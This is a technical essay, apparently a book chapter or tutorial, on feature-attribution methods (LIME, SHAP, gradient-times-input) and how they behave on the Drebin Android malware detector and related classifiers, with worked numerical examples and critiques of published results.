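Lundberg and Lee pay little attention to missingness, since all six of their methods already satisfy it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that every earlier local method known to its authors satisfies missingness too. The raw gradient, which Baehrens and colleagues proposed ten years earlier, is a counterexample if a zero counts as missing.

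According to Lundberg and Lee, only one method of this form has all three properties. It uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a payout among the players of a cooperative game. For "Not bad", a word's Shapley value is its average effect on the probability when the two words are added to an empty review one at a time, in both orders. "Not" changes the probability by −0.1 if it comes first and by +0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. "Bad" changes it by −0.4 or +0.3, which gives −0.05. The two values add up to 0.20, the difference between the full review's 0.70 and the empty review's 0.50. Gradient-times-input satisfies missingness here but is far from complete, because its values of 0.6 and 0.3 add up to 0.90.

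*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that Lundberg and Lee never proved their uniqueness claim and didn't specify some of the sets in their definitions. In the paper's formula, a feature's Shapley value is a sum over the sets of present features that include it. An absent feature is in none of these sets, so its value is zero.

LIME and the Shapley values disagree about whether "bad" made the review look more positive. They disagree because LIME gives the empty review almost no weight. Lundberg and Lee show that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if the full and empty inputs get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match both exactly. LIME and SHAP also disagree over sign with real classifiers. For the app that Fan and colleagues examined, permission to read text messages counted towards malware under LIME (+0.0110) and against it under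 SHAP (−0.0854).

### When "missing" means "unknown"

So far, a missing word has been one that is not in the document. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method that Lundberg and Lee built on Shapley values, treats a missing feature as one whose value is unknown and averages over the values it might have. For a linear classifier with independent features, the result is the contribution measured from the average input, as in Rousseeuw's car example:

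φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

A count of zero is now a known value like any other, so missingness doesn't apply to it. SHAP therefore satisfies missingness on paper and can still give relevance to words that a document lacks, just as an average reference does for absent permissions. (Lundberg and Lee print the constant as b, but it has to be the score of the average input for the relevances to add up.)

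Neither definition is wrong, but an analyst who reads that a method satisfies missingness still has to check which definition of "missing" applies. For gradient-times-input, a missing feature is one that is absent from the document.

### Different runs, different weights

LIME's main weakness is that its coefficients depend on which copies it randomly draws. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as fairly robust to this noise because close copies count for more. They are right about "Not bad", since any run that includes the three closest copies gives practically the same coefficients. But if all four copies count equally and are equally likely, the coefficients depend on how often each copy is drawn. The coefficient of "bad" is then −0.05 on average, with a standard error of 0.035 in a run of 100 copies, so about one run in thirteen would give it the wrong sign. With 5,000 copies, the software's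 default, the standard error falls to 0.005 and a wrong sign is very unlikely.

A review with 30 distinct words has about a billion possible copies, and 5,000 is a tiny sample of them. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients converge given enough copies, but the number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. Doubling a document's vocabulary multiplies that number by 512, and it also includes a factor of about 10⁶⁹ at the default settings. This upper limit is very loose, because the coefficients in their repeated runs with 5,000 copies stayed close to the predicted values on reviews of about 30 distinct words. Still, neither the proof nor those runs give much reason to expect stable coefficients for an email with 1,000 distinct words.

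The LIME software lets users fix the random numbers, which makes an explanation repeatable but no more accurate. Using more copies reduces the noise but requires more runs of the classifier. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

The kernel width sets how quickly closeness falls off with distance, and generating more copies does not help choose it. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to do so. In one review they show, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a width of 0.1 and positive above 0.2; the default is 0.25. The coefficient of "bad" also changes sign, from +0.3 at the default to −0.05 when all copies count equally. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME can be credible for one input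 and not for another, so a few sensible explanations do not guarantee that the next will be sensible. If the classifier has a usable gradient, gradient-times-input needs neither random copies nor a kernel width, and it gives the same relevances every time.

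## Android apps: multiplying the gradient by the input

Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware, explains a decision by listing the app's features with the largest weights. Melis and colleagues wanted similar explanations for nonlinear classifiers, which may detect more malware but have no fixed feature weights to list. The gradient is the natural substitute for the weights, but it can also be large for features the app doesn't have, so Melis and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input.

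### Eight sets of strings

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced the detector in *Drebin*. It is light enough to run on a phone, and it never executes the app it examines. It extracts eight sets of strings from the app's manifest, a file that declares what the app needs, and from the app's disassembled code.

| Source | Set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Hardware components | android.hardware.telephony |
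| Manifest | Requested permissions | SEND_SMS |
| Manifest | App components | name of a background service |
| Manifest | Filtered intents | BOOT_COMPLETED |
| Code | Restricted API calls | sendTextMessage |
| Code | Used permissions | SEND_SMS |
| Code | Suspicious API calls | getDeviceId |
| Code | Network addresses | hostname of a server |

An API call is a request to one of Android's built-in functions. An intent is a message between apps or between parts of one app. Malware often listens for the BOOT_COMPLETED intent, which lets it start as soon as the phone has rebooted.

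Every distinct string becomes a feature with the value 0 or 1. Each string has a prefix that identifies its set, so requesting the SEND_SMS permission and using it are two separate features.

The original collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps produced roughly 545,000 features. According to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018), an app has 48 of them on average, or about one in 11,000. Newer apps have more. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) report a median of 199 strings per app for 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, and *AndroTruth* (2025) reports a median of 79 for a collection of malware. The number of distinct features has also grown. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) counts three million in a newer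 collection, of which only 600,000 occur in at least two apps.

Most of these strings are names that a developer made up. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) found that component names and network addresses make up at least 88.9% of the features in each of their four datasets. Such a name can weigh heavily in a decision even if it has nothing to do with what the app does. When the researchers renamed one screen in a malicious app, Drebin no longer detected the app.

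A zero in the vector means only that Drebin did not find the string. Arp and colleagues concede that their detector can miss code that an app hides or downloads later. Some strings in the app have no entry at all because they were not in the training data. In the apps that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct strings from the test period never occurred in the training year. Many detectors also cut the vocabulary to 10,000 strings, which covers a median of 27% of an app's strings in the same test period. Gradient-based explanations cannot include strings that have no entry.

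### The heaviest weights

A linear support vector machine finds the weights that separate malware from benign apps with the widest margin. Its score for an app is the sum of the weights of the strings the app contains. Arp and colleagues compare this score with a threshold instead of adding a bias. Absent strings add nothing, so for an average app the phone can skip more than 99.99% of the vocabulary.

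While adding up the weights, Drebin keeps the k largest that count toward malware and turns each into a sentence, such as "App uses suspicious API call" and the call's name. One app from the GoldDream malware family requested 16 permissions, a list that many users would ignore. Drebin's explanation listed the app's text messages and its contact with an external server.

Every present feature has the value 1, so its weight equals its gradient times its value. Drebin was therefore listing gradient-times-input in 2014, two years before the product was named. Arp and colleagues list only the evidence for malware. But Melis and colleagues describe Drebin as ranking present features by absolute weight, which would also include evidence that an app is benign, as their own method does.

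The weights look more independent than they are. For FakeInstaller, a family that sends expensive text messages, the four features with the largest average weights all reflect that behaviour: a suspicious call for sending messages (1.12), the SEND_SMS permission (0.84), the telephony hardware (0.57) and the restricted call sendTextMessage (0.52). Requesting permission to use text messages automatically adds the telephony entry to an app's manifest, so the slope for SEND_SMS with that entry held fixed describes a change that nobody can make.

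### Slopes borrowed from training apps

Melis and colleagues applied their method to two curved classifiers. One is a support vector machine with an RBF (radial basis function) kernel, which scores an app by its similarity to certain training apps. The other is a random forest, which they explained through a surrogate model that is also an RBF support vector machine. The same formula therefore produces both sets of slopes:

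f(x) = Σ cᵢ·k(x, xᵢ) + b, where k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The xᵢ are the support vectors, the training apps that lie close to the boundary between the classes or on the wrong side of it. The coefficient cᵢ is positive for malware and negative for benign apps. With features of 0 and 1, ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the number of features in which the two apps differ. The constant γ sets how much each difference reduces the similarity. When Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) tuned such a classifier on Drebin's features in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, they typically arrived at γ = 0.01. Each difference then reduces the similarity by about 1%, and two apps that differ in 100 features have a similarity of 0.37.

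*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives the gradient of this score, which an attacker can use to find changes that evade detection. For feature j, the slope is

∂f/∂xⱼ = −2γ Σ cᵢ·k(x, xᵢ)·(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if support vector i has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. If the app lacks the feature, xⱼ is 0, and every support vector that also lacks it drops out of the sum. What remains is

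slope at an absent feature = 2γ Σ cᵢ·k(x, xᵢ), over the support vectors that have the feature

Suppose an app doesn't have READ_SMS, the permission to read text messages, and only two support vectors do. One is malware with c = +1 and differs from the app in 20 features, so its similarity is 0.82. The other is benign with c = −1 and differs in 60 features, so its similarity is 0.55. The slope for READ_SMS is 2 × 0.01 × (0.82 − 0.55) = 0.0054. It is positive because the app is more similar to the malware than to the benign support vector, and it would be the same whether or not the app had anything to do with text messages.

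So an absent feature has a nonzero slope whenever some support vector has the feature, unless the terms cancel. A thousand support vectors with 48 features each could give nonzero slopes to as many as 48,000 features. If an absent feature occurs in only one support vector, its slope is 2γ·cᵢ·k(x, xᵢ), which is the same for every absent feature found only in that training app. A single similar piece of malware can therefore fill the top of the ranking with its own component names, all tied.

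Linear support vector machines also have slopes for features that an app lacks. The weight of feature j is the sum of cᵢ over the support vectors that have that feature, which is the formula above without the similarities and the factor 2γ. Drebin didn't show users these slopes because it listed only the weights it had added to the score.

### Keeping the present features

Melis and colleagues restore Drebin's restriction to present features by multiplying the gradient by the input, entry by entry, and then apply l1 normalisation:

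v = ∇f(x)·x

r = v / ‖v‖₁

When features are 0 or 1, multiplying the gradient by the input sets the slopes of absent features to zero and leaves those of present features unchanged. This depends on coding absence as 0, because if absent features were coded as 1 and present ones as 0, the multiplication would zero out the slopes of the present features instead.

A small linear detector illustrates both steps. It has six features and a bias of −0.6, and the app has three of them. The permissions SEND_SMS, INTERNET and GET_ACCOUNTS let an app send text messages, go online and list the user's accounts. LAUNCHER is an intent category for a component that starts when the user opens the app.

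| Feature | Value | Slope | Share of all slopes | Slope × value | Share after the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare web address | 0 | +2.0 | 31% | 0 | 0% |
| READ_SMS | 0 | +1.5 | 23% | 0 | 0% |
| SEND_SMS | 1 | +1.2 | 19% | +1.2 | 60% |
| GET_ACCOUNTS | 0 | −0.9 | −14% | 0 | 0% |
| LAUNCHER | 1 | −0.5 | −8% | −0.5 | −25% |
| INTERNET | 1 | +0.3 | 5% | +0.3 | 15% |

The score is 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the detector flags the app. In the raw gradient's ranking, a web address that the app never contacts comes first and a permission it never requested comes second. After the multiplication, SEND_SMS ranks first, and the analyst sees only features that are in the app.

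The filter also hides absences that matter. About 96% of the apps in Drebin's data have LAUNCHER. If this app lacked it, the score would rise from 0.4 to 0.9, and the explanation would be SEND_SMS with 80% and INTERNET with 20%. An analyst could not tell from this that the app lacked a common sign of harmlessness. With the average app as the reference input, the absence of LAUNCHER would contribute −0.5 × (0 − 0.96) = +0.48, more than INTERNET does. Something similar probably happened in Drebin's false alarms. According to Arp and colleagues, most of the benign apps that it flagged used text messages and sensitive data, and they often had very little benign behaviour to offset these. Drebin's explanation could list the text messages, but not the shortage of benign features.

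### What the entries add up to

Melis and colleagues took the idea from the directional derivative, which is the slope of the score in a chosen direction. Here the direction is x itself, and the entries of v add up to

Σ vⱼ = ∇f(x)·x (now as a dot product) = the rate at which f(tx) changes with t, at t = 1

This is how fast the score would rise if all present features grew together in proportion. (The directional derivative usually refers to a direction of length 1, which would require dividing this sum by the length of x.)

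They also describe the multiplication as projecting the gradient onto x, which isn't quite right. That projection would be a multiple of x, so with features of 0 and 1 it would give every present feature the same relevance. In the example, SEND_SMS, INTERNET and LAUNCHER would each get 0.33, whereas the entrywise product gives them different values.

For a linear model, the entries of v add up to w·x = f(x) − b. In the six-feature detector, they add up to 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.0, which equals the score minus the bias, 0.4 − (−0.6). The bias is the score of an app with no features, so gradient times input satisfies completeness with a reference input of all zeros.

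That does not hold for curved models, as with the review "Not bad". With the earlier score 3·x₁·x₂ − 1, the products for an app that can both read contacts and send messages add up to 6, but its score is only 3 higher than that of an app with neither permission, because each permission gets credit for the whole effect of the pair. If the app can only read contacts, the only nonzero slope is the one for sending messages. Multiplying by the input removes it, even though the app counts as benign because it lacks that permission.

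### Turning relevances into shares

Multiplying the gradient by the input sets the relevance of absent features to zero, though Melis and colleagues write that they normalise v "to ensure that only non-null features in x are identified as relevant". Normalising can't do this, because dividing a vector by a positive number never turns a non-zero entry into zero. In the example, normalising the raw gradient without the multiplication leaves absent features with 69% of the total.

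Later work by the same group separates the steps correctly. In their 2020 paper, Melis and colleagues define the method as the product alone and say that the multiplication is what leaves out absent features. SecML's *Android Malware Detection*, a tutorial for the Python library they used in that paper, also computes the product first. It divides by the l1 norm on a separate line, and a comment explains that the division is for displaying values from 0 to 100.

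Normalisation leaves the order of the features within an app unchanged, but it helps when comparing classifiers, whose scores may be on different scales. For example, multiplying a classifier's weights and bias by ten makes every entry of v ten times as large but changes neither its decisions nor the normalised shares. Melis and colleagues also average the relevances over many apps to describe a whole class or malware family, and normalisation prevents a few apps with steep slopes from dominating the average.

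Shares also answer a complaint about Drebin's original explanations. Daoudi and colleagues give the example of an app from the DroidKungFu family whose top feature had a weight of 0.966. This number doesn't reveal how much of the evidence came from that feature, because the app's other features may add up to far more. In one of their test sets, the number of features with positive weights ranged from four to more than a hundred per malicious app. Five features could be the whole case against one app and a small part of the case against another. With shares, the difference is visible. The ten largest relevances in SecML's malicious example add up to 67% of the total, and those in its benign example to 48%. (The tutorial puts both at more than about 50%.)

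These two apps also show that a feature's share depends on what else is in the app. Both have the INTERNET permission, which has the same weight in each because the detector is linear, but its share is 5.60% in the benign app and 5.83% in the malicious one. The shares of LAUNCHER and of the permission to make the phone vibrate differ by the same factor, 1.04, because the benign app's l1 norm is about 4% larger. In the six-feature example, adding READ_SMS to the app would reduce the share of SEND_SMS from 60% to 34%, although SEND_SMS would still add 1.2 to the score.

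Dividing by the l1 norm removes the size of the score. Suppose the detector had three more features with weights of 0.12, 0.03 and −0.05, and another app contained only those. Its shares would be 60%, 15% and −25%, the same as in the first app. But its score would be 0.10 − 0.6 = −0.5, and the detector would classify it as benign. Printing two more numbers beside the shares, the score and the l1 norm, would prevent this confusion.

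The division is impossible if v is zero. This happens when an app contains no feature from the vocabulary, or when all its present features have a slope of zero, as in the app that can read contacts but not send messages. A program should then report that no present feature has any relevance, which does not mean that the decision had no reason.

### Comparing the product with removal

For a linear detector, the product equals the amount the score falls when a present feature is removed. An analyst would probably read the product the same way for a nonlinear detector. Melis and colleagues don't compare the product with the actual drop in score for their RBF model, so the algebra and numbers that follow are not theirs.

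For a present feature j, let S₁ be the sum of cᵢ·k(x, xᵢ) over the support vectors that have the feature, and S₀ the same sum over those that lack it. Removing the feature creates one more difference from each support vector that has it and one fewer from each that lacks it. This multiplies the similarities in S₁ by e^(−γ) and those in S₀ by e^γ. For small γ, these factors are close to 1 − γ and 1 + γ, so the score falls by about

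γ(S₁ − S₀)

The product is different. The slope formula for xⱼ = 1 contains only the support vectors that lack the feature, which gives

vⱼ = −2γ·S₀

The fall in the score minus the product is γ(S₁ + S₀). Together, S₁ and S₀ cover all support vectors, so this difference equals γ(f(x) − b), which is the same for every present feature.

With γ = 0.01, S₁ = 0.6 and S₀ = 0.2, the product is −0.004, which marks the feature as evidence that the app is benign. But removing the feature lowers the score by about 0.004, so its presence made the app look more like malware. The exact fall is 0.00396, so the approximation does not cause the wrong sign.

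The error comes from the squared difference (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² inside the kernel. Removing the feature changes this term from 0 to 1 if the support vector has the feature and from 1 to 0 if it doesn't. But the term's slope at xⱼ = 1 is 0 for support vectors that have the feature and 2 for those that don't, so the former are left out of the gradient and the latter are counted twice. The score 3·x₁·x₂ − 1 is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so gradient times input exactly equals the effect of removing the feature.

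A constant gap preserves the order of the signed values but can change their signs and magnitudes. The table compares three features of one app, each with S₁ + S₀ = 0.8.

| Feature | S₁ | S₀ | Product | Fall in score on removal | Share by product | Share by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.002 | +0.010 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.004 | +0.004 | −25% | 25% |
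| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.002 | −62.5% | −12.5% |

Both measures rank A highest and C lowest when signs are kept. But Melis and colleagues rank features by absolute relevance, and the two measures then give opposite orders, with C first by product and last by removal. An analyst using the product would conclude that C makes the app look mostly benign, while removal indicates that A makes it look like malware.

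Slopes for absent features err in the opposite direction. Adding an absent feature changes the score by about γ(S₁ − S₀), but its slope is 2γ·S₁, which is too high by the same γ(f(x) − b). So when the score is above the bias, the gradient makes present features look too benign and absent ones too malicious. When the score is below the bias, both errors change sign.

It is unclear how often this reverses a real ranking, because Melis and colleagues give the scores of a few apps but not the bias or the l1 norms. The correction is easy, since adding γ(f(x) − b) to each present feature's product before normalisation gives the first-order effect of removing that feature. An analyst could also remove each present feature in turn and rerun the detector. That takes only 48 runs for an average app in Drebin's data, though the largest app in the collection of Herzog and colleagues contains 36,265 strings.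 For the random forest, neither approach corrects for any difference between the surrogate and the forest unless the analyst runs the removals on the forest itself.

*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) takes another approach to classifiers of this kind, including support vector machines. It divides the score into parts, approximates each part by a linear function, and multiplies that function's weights by the difference between the input and a reference point. If the reference point is zero, absent features get no relevance, as with gradient-times-input. A nonzero reference point can give them some relevance, because their values can then differ from it.

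## Android apps: what the explanations showed

Melis and colleagues tested gradient-times-input on Drebin's features for 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. They counted an app as malicious if at least five virus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. In each of five runs, they trained three classifiers on 60,000 randomly chosen apps and tested them on the remaining 66,944. The classifiers were a linear support vector machine like Drebin's, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, and a random forest of at most 30 trees. They had no independent record of what made each app malicious, so they could describe the explanations but could not check whether they were correct.

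### Three apps

The paper lists the ten largest shares for a benign app and for two pieces of malware, from the SmsWatcher and Plankton families. The table summarises the explanations of the linear classifier.

| | Benign app | SmsWatcher | Plankton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with the largest share | SEND_SMS | SEND_SMS | getNetworkOperator |
| Its share | 26.89% | 10.94% | 3.00% |
| Share of LAUNCHER | −15.40% | −6.26% | −2.50% |
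| Ten largest shares, ignoring signs | 88% | 70% | 21% |
| Fewest features the app can have | 15 | 19 | 62 |

The last row follows from the shares. In the Plankton sample, the tenth-largest share is 1.52%, and the lower-ranked features account for the remaining 78.9%. Each has a share of at most 1.52%, so there are at least 52 of them.

An app with many features has small shares because 100% is split more ways. The shares of SEND_SMS and LAUNCHER are both 2.46 times as large in the benign app as in the SmsWatcher sample, so the SmsWatcher sample's l1 norm is 2.46 times the benign app's. If the Plankton sample's explanation comes from the same trained classifier, that app's l1 norm is about 6.2 times the benign app's. The call getNetworkOperator, which identifies the phone's network operator, would have a share of about 18% on the benign app's scale, more than LAUNCHER. The linear classifier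 was more confident about the Plankton sample than about either of the other apps, so a top share of 3% doesn't mean the evidence was weak.

In the SmsWatcher sample, three component names (SMSActivity, SMSForwarder and SettingsActivity, all with the same developer's prefix) each have a share of exactly 9.72%. They occur in no benign apps and in 0.04% of the malicious ones, which is two apps in the whole collection or one in a typical training set. The classifier therefore probably learned all three weights from a single other sample, which would explain why they are equal. The three shares add up to 29%, but they represent one fact, that the app has the same component names as a known piece of malware, which is useful for identifying its family.

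The scores printed with these explanations make sense only as confidence in the true class. The linear classifier flags an app if f(x) ≥ 0, and it wrongly flagged the benign app, whose printed score is −0.17, so f(x) for this app was +0.17. The paper prints the forest's probabilities for the three apps as 0.77%, 0.3% and 0.9%, presumably meaning 77%, 30% and 90%, which would match 23, 9 and 27 votes from 30 trees. On this reading, the forest was right about the benign app and the Plankton sample and wrong about the SmsWatcher sample, as the paper reports.

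### A surrogate for the random forest

Melis and colleagues trained the surrogate model, an RBF support vector machine, on the forest's decisions. Its classifications matched the forest's on more than 99% of the test apps.

The surrogate's 99% agreement with the forest is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 4.4% of the apps are malicious. A program that always answered "benign" would match about 95.6% of the true labels, and probably a similar percentage of the forest's predictions. The surrogate clearly does better than that, but the remaining 1% of a test set is 669 apps, and a test set contains only about 2,960 malicious ones. If all the disagreements were on malicious apps, the surrogate would differ from the forest on more than a fifth of them. The agreement rate on the apps that the forest flagged would be more informative.

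The surrogate can also match the forest's decisions without matching its slopes, and the explanation consists of slopes. The three apps show that even the scores can differ considerably. The forest was 77% confident that the benign app was benign and 70% confident that the SmsWatcher sample was. The surrogate's scores towards "benign" were 0.10 for the benign app and 1.43 for the SmsWatcher sample, so it was much more confident about the app the forest was less confident about.

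Melis and colleagues say the forest classified the benign app correctly because several features had negative relevance, whereas the linear classifier treated almost all the features as malicious. But the difference is modest, since three of the linear classifier's ten largest relevances are negative, compared with at least four for the forest's surrogate. SEND_SMS ranks first in both, with about a quarter of the total relevance.

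The paper does not settle how the choice of surrogate affects the explanations. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026) avoids the need for a surrogate by applying SHAP, which does not require gradients, directly to a random forest.

### A permission with the wrong sign

RECEIVE_SMS, the permission to receive text messages, occurs in 38.36% of malicious apps and 2.43% of benign ones. Yet in the SmsWatcher sample, the linear classifier gives it a share of −4.82% and the forest's surrogate gives it −8.02%, which marks it as evidence that the app is benign. Seven of the eleven negative relevances in the linear classifier's three lists belong to features that are more common in malware.

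The sign may still be correct, because a weight measures a feature's effect with all other features held fixed, and features related to text messages tend to occur together. SEND_SMS occurs in 53.89% of malicious apps and 3.19% of benign ones. If we assume for simplicity that every app with RECEIVE_SMS also has SEND_SMS, subtracting the percentages for RECEIVE_SMS from those for SEND_SMS gives the share of apps in each class that have SEND_SMS but not RECEIVE_SMS.

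| Permissions | Malicious apps | Benign apps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS only | 15.53% | 0.76% | 20 |
| SEND_SMS and RECEIVE_SMS | 38.36% | 2.43% | 16 |

Both combinations point strongly to malware, the second slightly less so. A logistic regression fitted to these figures would give SEND_SMS a weight of about +3.8 and RECEIVE_SMS a weight of about −0.26. One possible reason for the negative weight is that an ordinary messaging app has to receive texts as well as send them, while malware that runs up charges only has to send them. The real classifiers used many more features, so this calculation shows only how the negative sign could have arisen.

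The −4.82% means that RECEIVE_SMS lowered the score given everything else in this app, not that the permission is typical of benign apps.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can even have a large weight when it is unrelated to the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance:

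x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s

The classifier subtracts the second channel to remove the heartbeat from the first. The second channel is useless for predicting s on its own, but the classifier would make more errors without it. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable.

The gradient is (1, −1) for every input, so both channels appear equally strong. Multiplying by the input doesn't solve the problem. We can see this by setting s = 1 and trying three different values of the disturbance.

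| d | x₁ | x₂ | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 55% | −45% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| −5 | −4 | −5 | −44% | 56% |

The classifier gives the same correct answer each time. But in the last row, the channel that contains only heartbeat appears to be the main evidence for that answer, and the channel with the signal to be evidence against it. Gradient-times-input gives the suppressor an attribution of zero only when the suppressor's value is zero.

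A suppressor can also have a larger weight than the informative feature. In a second example from the same paper, the first channel correlates with the class at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive formulas for many explanation methods on a two-feature problem of this type. They propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Raw gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all fail this criterion because they assign importance to the suppressor. (Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, although for a linear classifier the method gives the weight times the difference from the reference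 input, but the suppressor's relevance is non-zero either way.) A deletion test wouldn't expose the problem, because removing the suppressor makes the classifier less accurate.

Methods that take the training data into account can avoid this problem. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. This covariance is zero for the heartbeat channel. For RECEIVE_SMS it would probably be positive, since the permission is much more common in malware. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear classifiers by first fitting a linear model around the input. It reports fewer false attributions than other methods on a benchmark with known answers.

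A drawback of the correction is that a permission with a weight of zero can still have a positive covariance with the output, just because it tends to accompany permissions that the detector does use. Removing it from an app would leave the score unchanged. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither kind of explanation is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same dispute over Shapley values. One version sets a feature to its reference value regardless of the others, which suits debugging. The other measures how the expected prediction changes once the feature's value is known.

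For malware, both versions have drawbacks. The first evaluates combinations of features that no real program would have. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that the second can give relevance to features the model never uses, and can reverse the sign of that relevance when the data change. The second also splits the credit for one feature among redundant copies.

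Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to interpret the reading. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be exploiting that attribute or removing its influence from the other features, and you can't tell which from the weight alone. This seems a sound warning against reading weights as facts about the world, but it matters less to someone who wants to know how the score would change if an app dropped a permission.

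It is unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many methods assigned relevance to suppressors in simulations, but describes the practical effect as hard to estimate. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, are more optimistic. They added artificial signals to recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain and trained linear classifiers to detect them. Electrodes without a signal received high weights only when the signals were weak, and even then they rarely reached the top ten. The researchers acknowledge that they made many arbitrary choices and did not vary the noise correlations between electrodes, which produce suppressors.

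On images, another cause may matter more than suppression. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs. The watermark was a clue to the class in some training sets, unrelated to the class in others, and missing from the rest. Five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases, and its link to the class made almost no difference. If suppression were the main cause, the methods should have highlighted the watermark much less for networks that had never seen one in training.

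RECEIVE_SMS is strongly associated with malware, so it is not a pure suppressor. It is a relevant feature even by the rule of Wilming and colleagues, and only its sign is misleading. Without the joint frequencies of the features, we cannot tell how many other entries in the three lists are there because they correct for something else.

### Averages over families

To describe what a classifier had learned overall, Melis and colleagues averaged each feature's share over benign apps, malicious apps and each of the 15 largest malware families, which range from FakeInstaller (901 samples) to GoldDream (67). The five features with the highest average in each of these 17 groups give 44 distinct features. According to the paper, these features distinguish the families by how they communicate, what information they steal, and particular component names or web addresses.

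The authors also averaged the relevances within each of Drebin's eight feature sets and concluded that permissions and suspicious API calls matter most for identifying malware. The size of the sets may have influenced this result. Component names and network addresses make up most of the vocabulary, but any one app contains very few of them. If the authors averaged over every feature in a set, the averages for these two sets would be close to zero however much the detector relies on them. Summing the relevances in each set would avoid this.

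An average share combines how common a feature is with how much it matters when present. A feature with a 3% share in every app has the same average as one with a 30% share in a tenth of the apps. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can play down features that are highly relevant for only a few samples. In an extreme case, if the SmsWatcher component names have a 9.72% share in only two of the 5,615 malicious apps, their average over all malware is 0.003%. Apps with few features also have a disproportionate influence on the average, because each feature's share is large. In a curved classifier, positive and negative shares of the same feature can cancel out in the average.

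Even within a single malware family, explanations can vary too much for one average to represent them. Daoudi and colleagues listed the five features with the largest positive weights for each malware sample in a close replica of Drebin's data. If every sample in a family had the same explanation, the family's lists would contain only five distinct features in total. The lists for the 142 DroidKungFu samples contained 48, and those for the 27 Kmin samples contained 11.

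All three classifiers had similar average relevances, which Melis and colleagues attribute to the classifiers being trained on the same data. Classifiers with similar averages can still make different decisions. For example, the linear classifier caught the SmsWatcher sample, but the forest missed it.

### Do a few features decide?

Melis and colleagues conclude that all the classifiers give high relevance to a very small set of features in each decision, and infer that attackers could evade detection by changing only a few. The benign app fits this description, with 88% of its relevance in ten features, but the ten largest shares in the Plankton sample add up to only 21%. Three apps are too few to show which is more typical, and the paper doesn't report how concentrated the relevances were across the test set.

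Daoudi and colleagues give better evidence, but it supports a different claim, that a detector can manage with a few hundred features. On the replica of Drebin's data, a detector trained on 296 of the 389,957 features had an F1 score of 0.934, compared with 0.944 for the full set. On apps from 2019, 73 features out of 1.2 million gave 0.972 instead of 0.979. These results do not show that a detector trained on all the features relies on only a few in each decision, because many features carry the same information and the weights can be spread across them.

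One experiment used detectors trained on a single feature, the one most informative about the class. For the replica of Drebin's data this was SEND_SMS, which occurs in 53.4% of the malware and 4.3% of the benign apps. That detector found no malware at all, probably because benign apps far outnumber malware. Only about 36% of the apps with SEND_SMS are malicious, so "benign" is the better guess for any app, whether or not it has this feature. A feature can therefore have the largest share in an explanation and still be far too weak to justify the decision alone.

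For 2019, the best single feature was a call to getSystemService, which gives an app access to the phone's built-in services. The call occurs in 97.7% of benign apps but only 17.3% of malware, 78.6% of which came from a single family. The detector found 82.7% of the malware, exactly the share that lacks the call, and its precision also matches that of a rule that flags every app without it. The detector identifies malware only by the absence of this call, so gradient-times-input is zero for every app it flags. The raw gradient would at least show that adding the call lowers the score.

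### Newer explanations of Android detectors

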